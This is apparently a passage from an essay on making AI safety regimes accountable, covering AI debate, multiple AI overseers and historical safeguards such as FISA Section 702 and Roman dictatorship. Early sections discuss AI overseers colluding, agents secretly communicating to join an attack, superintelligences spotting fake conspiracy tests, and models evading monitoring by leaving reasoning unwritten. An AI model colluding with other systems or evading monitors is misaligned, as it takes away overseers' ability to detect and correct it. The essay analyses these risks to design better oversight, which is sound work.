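Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise very capable AI systems in roughly this way, by having two of the systems debate in front of a human judge. The method shows that Rost's two categories leave out reasoning that is incomprehensible as a whole but easy to understand part by part. An honest opponent makes such reasoning contestable. Debate doesn't help if the judge can't understand the individual steps, or if the case rests on thousands of small judgements with no single mistake to point to.

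The advocate also has to be capable enough to find the mistake, and one much weaker than the overseer may miss it. If it is equally capable, the biologist can't follow its reasoning either, and has to trust it. But this is a much smaller problem, because an advocate that can only write appeals can mislead her but can't close her laboratory, and she can replace it. She should be more worried if the company that built the overseer also supplies the advocate, since she would then be relying on her opponent to argue her case.

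Even a brilliant advocate needs somewhere to argue. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that people need a real review of decisions. The provider must not be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear, the reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, and a successful challenge must lead to a remedy. None of this requires the biologist to understand the overseer, so governments could provide it however AI develops.

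### Several overseers that check one another

Rost suggests that any workable proposal would probably need several AI systems that restrain each other, since one superintelligence might be able to tell whether another is behaving well even if no person can.

The danger is that AI overseers join forces. Two strangers who live beside a park are rarely what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team, because they don't know each other's wishes or share a plan. AI overseers would probably learn each other's wishes and form a shared plan much more easily.

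AI overseers would need a fast way to warn each other about threats, and they could use the same channel to make other plans. If they were copies of one model, they might not even need to talk, because each could infer the others' goals from its own and the same plan would seem obvious to all of them. Isolating them may not be enough. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack.

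Overseers that continually pooled information and planned joint responses to new dangers would also be more like Pettit's local council, which can make new plans, than his lifeguards, who have only a few ready-made ones. They could therefore cooperate for purposes that nobody had foreseen.

People can do things to AI systems that they couldn't decently do to their neighbours. They can read every message, erase memories and use models from different makers. They can also send fake invitations to conspire. If nine in ten of the invitations an AI overseer received came from inspectors, it would probably be caught if it accepted one or failed to report it. These tests could work well on AI systems a little more capable than people, but superintelligent ones might be able to tell which invitations were fake.

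Overseers can also fail together without conspiring. Three models trained on similar data may all miss the same kind of abuse, in which case the arithmetic for the central bank's checks applies to them as well. Models with less in common would be more useful, partly because people can notice a disagreement without understanding it. A patient whose two doctors disagree knows to ask more questions, even if she can't tell which is right. Governments could suspend any decision the overseers disagreed on until a court had reviewed it.

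Even if the overseers reliably kept each other in check, people might not be free. If freedom requires people to control a power themselves, those protected only by rivalry among AI systems would be like peasants who are safe only while their lords are busy watching each other. Lovett and Pettit note that some republicans also accept control by allies who make common cause with the person at risk, but an AI ally that could change sides wouldn't be enough. The arrangement would come closer to satisfying both views if different public bodies, such as a parliament and a court, could each dismiss one of the overseers and keep the others running.

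### What already applies to present systems

Nobody has to live under a superintelligence yet. Companies can still retrain and withdraw their models, and somebody can understand the evidence for most decisions that AI systems now make about people. Three conclusions depend on the overseer being far more intelligent than people: no expert could review it, no off switch would be sure to work, and tests and fake invitations would fail because it could see through them.

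However, hidden reasoning is already a problem. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from imperfect measures, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

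This is opacity in Rost's sense, so research might still reverse it. But he points out that even without superintelligence, checks can begin to fail together wherever AI systems improve faster than the tools for interpreting them. If a regulator, a court and a company's own safety team all rely on the same written reasoning, they may all miss something the model leaves out of it.

It is also now typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that such monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build them from their own models. A monitor and an agent from the same developer may share blind spots and may find it easier to cooperate with each other. The developer also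 decides what the monitor looks for and who hears about the results.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose putting independent evaluators inside the companies to test whether the monitors work, and have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The evaluators would not need to understand everything an agent was thinking. They could have an agent misbehave on purpose and see whether the monitor noticed. This would give outsiders evidence that doesn't come from the company, although under a voluntary pilot the company could presumably decline to invite them back.

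## Which safeguards make a safety power answerable to the people under it?

An evaluator that a company can choose not to invite back may find problems but can't make the company fix them. Governments have tried stronger safeguards, such as expiry dates, divided powers, courts and citizens' assemblies. Each addresses only some of the five questions for safety regimes, and each has failed somewhere, usually in a way that a designer could plan for.

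### Powers that expire

The Roman dictatorship is the standard example of a power that expires. The historian Livy tells how one dictator, Cincinnatus, left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day, although he could have stayed for six months. Writers from Machiavelli onwards admired the office, and Rousseau treated six months as a firm limit.

The Romans seem to have been less strict about the dictator's six-month limit. Lukas van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship* reports the legal historian Marc de Wilde's finding that six of the 94 recorded dictators significantly exceeded it, and that no surviving source mentions a controversy about this. The Romans cared whether a dictator stayed longer than necessary. Nomi Claire Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, found seven dictators who significantly changed the structure of government, which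 the office supposedly didn't allow.

According to van den Berge, the restraint on Roman dictators was mostly *fides publica*, a duty of good faith that was partly legal, partly religious and partly moral. This is awkward for republican theorists, because a ruler who steps down out of good faith looks like a kindly master. But other Romans also enforced *fides*, and an official who broke it risked disgrace and sometimes prosecution. No source reports a dictator abusing the office before the first century BC. Then Sulla and Julius Caesar, whose armies were loyal to them personally, used the office to rule as tyrants, and Caesar had himself made dictator for life.

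An expiry date on a ruler's power limits him only if the people who carry out his orders stop obeying when it passes. For an expiry date to limit a guardian AI with obedient robots, the robots would also have to stop obeying when it passed.

The philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that modern governments have made emergency rule permanent. During the Covid pandemic, he wrote that the state of exception "has truly become the normal condition." *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites him when warning that whoever holds an emergency power to override an AI overseer may start using it routinely.

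Agamben's claim is too strong. Britain's Parliament gave most of its temporary Covid powers a two-year limit, required a vote on them every six months, and let most of them expire in March 2022. But his worry fits other cases well. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. American emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them. Congress can vote to end one, but the president can veto the vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019. An expiry date is not an external control if the person who holds the power also renews it.

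Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, point out that stable democracies now seldom use the emergency clauses in their constitutions and instead pass ordinary laws that give the executive special powers for a time. This keeps the legislature involved, but a temporary law can become permanent through a series of routine votes.

### A surveillance programme that outlived its law

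Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) shows both what an expiry date can do and how a government can get around it. It let American intelligence agencies make companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search for the Americans' messages without a warrant.

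Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, it set a new date at every renewal, most recently 20 April 2026. That year's renewal went badly:

- On 17 April, after longer renewals had failed, Congress extended the law to 30 April, as Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* describes.
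- On 30 April, it extended the law to 12 June. The House vote was 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).
- On 12 June, the law lapsed.

The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because a secret court had approved another year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the likely end date as 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Two Senate committee chairs also urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary," to replace the lost authority.

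By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters wanted to renew it this way even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Attaching a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass defeats much of the purpose of a vote.

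Even so, the expiry dates have done some good, because Congress has changed the law mainly when renewing it. In 2024, for example, it wrote the FBI's approval rules for searching Americans' data into the statute. Those searches fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the drop came before the 2024 change, but while a renewal vote was approaching.

An expiry date sometimes works as a safeguard. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, expired in March 2020. According to a report to Congress by the Department of Justice (2026), the rules of 1998 have applied since then, except in older investigations.

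An AI safety law could avoid the trouble with Section 702 if its licences and orders couldn't outlast it and the legislature had to renew the law in a separate vote. That would give the law an outside check and elected representatives a regular say in the rules. But it wouldn't help a researcher if officials barred her from her profession a month after the vote.

### Dividing the power

Rome's ordinary government limited power by dividing it. Two consuls headed the government, and each could veto the other, which made it hard for either to become a king. The vetoes could also cause deadlock, and the Romans appointed dictators, whom no other official could veto, partly to break it. Anyone who divides a power over AI faces the same trade-off between limiting the power and being able to use it.

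One way to divide power is to have separate bodies write the rules, look for violations and punish them. The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did all three for years. It could bring a fraud case before a judge it employed. The *Wall Street Journal* calculated in 2015 that the SEC had won about 90% of contested cases before its own judges and 69% in federal court. The SEC chose where to bring each case, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a defendant would have had good reason to prefer the court. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks fines for fraud.

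The European Commission has a similar combination of powers over AI. It can amend the compute threshold, investigate a developer and fine it. The European Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine, but only if the developer goes to court.

The division is sharper in international nuclear inspections, where enforcement can be slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, but only the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can block them. The agency reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

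In Iraq, the same division of power between inspectors and the Security Council favoured the accused. Inspectors reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the Council did not authorise a war. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Dividing a power restrains only those who need the other body's cooperation, and a country that can attack alone may not need it. MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness, because its inspectors would depend on governments that could attack a data centre by themselves.

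Another way to divide power is to require several bodies to agree before anyone can act. Suppose three bodies share control of a switch that shuts down data centres. In a real emergency, each has an independent 90% chance of answering and agreeing within an hour. If someone proposes an abusive shutdown, each has a 5% chance of agreeing.

| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance of acting within an hour in a real emergency | Chance that an abusive shutdown goes ahead |
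|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring approval from two bodies instead of one makes abuse about 20 times less likely and slows the response very little. Requiring a third body's approval makes abuse rarer still, but would leave more than a quarter of real emergencies unanswered for over an hour. Designers should therefore be wary of unanimity, which MIRI's Executive Council requires.

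These figures apply only if the bodies decide independently. If one president can dismiss the heads of all three, the bodies may act as one. As with chip licences, the rule protects owners only if it applies to orders to stop chips, not to permission to keep them running.

Divided control provides an outside check and makes it harder to single someone out, because an official with a grudge has to persuade colleagues elsewhere. But it doesn't give the person under suspicion a way to speak for herself.

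### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was set up in 1978 to approve or refuse the government's requests to spy on particular people. It meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. Critics have long called it a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected only 21 applications in roughly 40 years, then denied 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017.

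Calling the court a "rubber stamp" is unfair because it alters so many of the government's requests. How often it refuses them depends on whether one counts proposed or final applications. In 2025, the government sent the court 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39% of them. But the government often rewrites or withdraws an application when the court raises concerns. The government requested surveillance in 250 of its 254 final applications, and the court approved surveillance in all 250.

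The more serious problem is that the court can't easily tell whether an application is accurate. The FBI is supposed to keep a file that supports every factual statement in an application. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) sampled 29 applications and found that none fully complied. The Justice Department then told the court about 209 errors in them, though it considered only four material. At least 183 of more than 7,000 applications had a missing or incomplete file.

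In an ordinary trial, the other side would look for such errors. A judge who hears only from the government can spot a weak argument but is unlikely to notice that an inconvenient fact is missing.

The court also supervises surveillance under Section 702, where it has found abuses but has not been able to end them. In 2019, it rebuked the FBI for tens of thousands of improper searches. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, analysts then ran more than 278,000 improper searches at the peak in late 2020 and early 2021.

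Compliance has since improved, though people disagree about how much. Reason (2026) reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, found that the FBI now follows the newest rules 98.5% of the time. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, replies that agents also searched for Americans' messages with a filtering tool, and that nobody audited those searches. If so, the 98.5% figure covers only audited searches.

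In March 2026, the court itself objected to such tools. Its ruling was secret, and The American Prospect (2026) points out that the public learned of it only because the *New York Times* found out. People whose messages the agencies had searched could not have complained, because they didn't know about the searches. When lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 in an ordinary court, the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 2013 because they couldn't show that the government was watching them.

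Both problems have remedies. According to a report by the oversight board (PCLOB), independent advisers must now take part in the court's annual review of Section 702, so the judges hear from someone besides the government. American police who tap a phone in a criminal case generally have to notify the target within 90 days of ending the tap, unless a judge allows a delay. An AI safety agency that secretly read a researcher's files could face the same rule. It would then need a judge's permission to delay telling her, and she could sue when she found out.

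A court can do more than the other safeguards for a person whom officials have singled out, if someone argues against the officials at the hearing and the person is notified afterwards. But a court applies the rules it is given and can't give her a say in writing them.

### Parliaments that can object

Under the European Union's "yellow card" procedure, national parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law on the ground that member states should handle the matter themselves. Each country has two votes, which are shared between its chambers if its parliament has two. If the objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for some police and justice laws, the Commission has to review the draft and explain its decision to keep, change or withdraw it.

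The right-to-strike proposal of 2012, known as Monti II, drew objections worth 19 of the 54 votes, one more than necessary. It would have declared the right to strike equal in status to companies' freedom to do business across borders, which trade unions saw as a threat. The Commission withdrew the proposal but denied that the parliaments' objection was correct.

The parliaments reached the threshold twice more, in 2013 when they objected to a proposed European public prosecutor and in 2016 when they objected to new pay rules for workers whose employers send them abroad. The Commission kept both proposals. The pay rules became law in 2018 despite protests from several eastern European countries whose workers they affected most.

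Monti II probably failed for a different reason. It needed the consent of every national government, so with a dozen parliaments opposed, it was unlikely to pass. The prosecutor's office went ahead in 2017 with only the countries that wanted it. The yellow card gave the objectors a delay and an explanation, but their protection came from the veto in the first case and the right to stay out in the second.

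Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China could amend the rules without the other members' consent. Even if a yellow card only delayed an amendment, it would make the two countries answer the other members' objections. The treaty could also let objectors block amendments that aren't urgent.

### Citizens who help to write the rules

Parliaments can be as remote from people as the regulators they supervise. In 2024, Taiwan's government asked a sample of ordinary citizens what to do about online investment scams, many of which used AI-generated videos of famous people. Audrey Tang, in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, who was the digital minister when the process began, describes how it worked:

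1. The government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to take part.
2. Anyone could help to set the agenda on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with one another's statements but can't reply to them.
3. The organisers chose 447 people who matched the population demographically and divided them among 44 online tables of about ten.
4. AI assistants transcribed the discussions, and language models combined the tables' proposals.
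5. The final package won more than 85% support across party lines, and the legislature passed amendments within months.

The citizens wanted advertisements to carry digital signatures and platforms to be liable for the money that victims lost. They also proposed slowing the connections of platforms that refused to comply. These were serious powers, and people without technical training discussed them sensibly. However, Tang is an enthusiast describing a project of Tang's own government. Most people also dislike fraud, and an assembly on whether the state should read private messages to prevent an epidemic would find it harder to agree.

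A representative sample can also overlook the people a rule affects most. If AI researchers were 0.2% of the population, an assembly of 447 would contain about one of them on average. Polis partly makes up for this by rewarding statements that appeal to otherwise opposed groups, with a larger bonus for appealing to small groups. This helps a minority get its views heard but doesn't give it the power to refuse a rule.

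The citizens had a voice but no control, and the legislature happened to follow their advice. In France, by contrast, President Macron gathered 150 randomly chosen citizens in 2019 to propose climate policies and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter," but he rejected some of them and parliament weakened others. When the members met again in 2021 to assess the government's response, they could only grade it, and they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

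In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly shaped the question put to voters, who made the final decision and removed the ban in a 2018 referendum with 66% of the vote.

Consultation gives people control when the power-holder can't prevent the consequences of ignoring it. A law could require the legislature to vote on an assembly's proposals within six months, or send them to a referendum if it refused. Tang suggests AI companies could commit in advance to adopting an assembly's code of conduct. That would be better than a survey, but a company that could later withdraw the commitment would still make the final decision.

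### Would the safeguards make a regime too slow?

Officials who fear losing a power are blunt about the harm they expect. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that losing Section 702 would "significantly impair U.S. security." Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. That figure shows how much officials use the power, but not how much they could learn by other means.

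Safeguards can also make people too cautious. The oversight board that praised the FBI's compliance worried that agents had become reluctant to make searches they ought to make. With AI, delay could be fatal. A system that is copying itself to computers around the world may spread too far to be recalled before a judge can rule, and an attacker could learn from a public hearing which weaknesses the regulators haven't found.

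The legal theorist Oren Gross concludes that officials may sometimes have to act outside the law in an emergency. Van den Berge prefers the Roman approach, in which officials have very broad powers but remain bound by principles of justice. Both approaches depend heavily on the officials' character. It would be better to let officials act first and require them to justify their actions soon afterwards.

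Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can approve emergency surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use what it collected. An AI safety regime could similarly let one official halt a data centre, but the halt would lapse after three days unless two of three independent bodies confirmed it.

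The cost of a mistaken halt would be bearable. A company that rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $1.44 million over three days (10,000 × $2 × 72 hours). The government could pay that to anyone it halted without good reason, and having to pay would also discourage officials from using the power as a weapon.

This works because a halt is reversible. Nobody can undo the bombing of a data centre, so several parties should have to agree to it beforehand. Where secrecy is needed, advocates with security clearances could argue against the government in a closed court, which would publish its reasons once the danger had passed. These safeguards don't fully answer the objection. If bombing a data centre within ten minutes were the only way to prevent a catastrophe, a rule that required agreement might let millions of people die. Anyone who wants that rule has to judge that such cases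 are much rarer than false alarms and pretexts.

Unchecked regimes have their own safety problems, because people hide information from them and they hide it from everyone else. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. The laboratory's work violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

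Dividing power can make people safer, as aviation shows. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration, which can take away a pilot's licence, asked pilots to report their own mistakes, but many were unwilling to confess to an agency that might punish them. The following year, NASA took over collecting the reports, removed the names and passed on the lessons. It has since received more than two million reports. Engineers at AI laboratories would probably also say more about near misses to a body that couldn't shut their laboratory down.

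These examples concern dangers that build up over months or years, when knowing about a problem matters more than acting within the hour. Contestability and safety mostly go together in such cases. They conflict in a fast emergency, so emergency exceptions should be brief, and someone other than the people who invoke them should review them.

### Five designs, with and without the safeguards

The table below scores five kinds of regime. In each cell, the first score is for the regime under general law alone, and the second is for the same regime with these safeguards added: a law that expires unless the legislature renews it; separate bodies to write rules, inspect and punish; agreement by two bodies out of three for anything longer than a brief halt; prompt notice and an independent appeal; and a guaranteed vote on proposals from citizens' assemblies. "Unproven" means that nobody has shown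 that the safeguards would hold against an AI far more capable than people.

| Regime | Does anyone outside check it? | Can people leave? | Is it unable to single people out? | Do the governed share in choosing the rules? | Can an affected person challenge a decision and win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute registry | Partly → Yes | Partly → Partly | Partly → Yes | Partly → Yes | Partly → Yes |
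| Licence-dependent chips | Partly → Yes | No → No | No → Partly | No → Partly | Partly → Yes |
| Pervasive monitoring | No → Partly | No → No | No → Partly | No → Partly | No → Partly |
| Company-run safeguards | Partly → Yes | Partly → Partly | No → Partly | No → Partly | No → Yes |
| Guardian AI | No → Unproven | No → No | No → Unproven | No → Unproven | No → Unproven |

The scores for choosing the rules apply to citizens. They would be lower for people whose chips a foreign country can control, since those people can't vote for its legislature or sit in its assemblies.

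People can appeal the shutdown of licence-dependent chips much more effectively if the chips keep running until the appeal is over. But this removes most of the difference between them and ordinary chips whose owner a court can order to stop. Monitoring is still rated "partly" because those doing it could eavesdrop on the people meant to check them. For a guardian AI, Tang suggests limits on its resources, a timer that ends its mandate, and fresh democratic approval before it takes on any new task, which are sensible limits if people can overpower the AI.

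None of the safeguards makes it easier to leave a provider. That requires a different kind of law. A Utah act in force since July 2026, for example, lets people move their social media connections to a rival service. A similar rule for chatbots would let users take their conversations and settings with them, but it would not help people whom every provider refused to serve.

The choice of regime matters at least as much as the safeguards. On every question, a registry with no safeguards does as well as or better than pervasive monitoring with all of them. But a registry can't detect a weapon made without chips.
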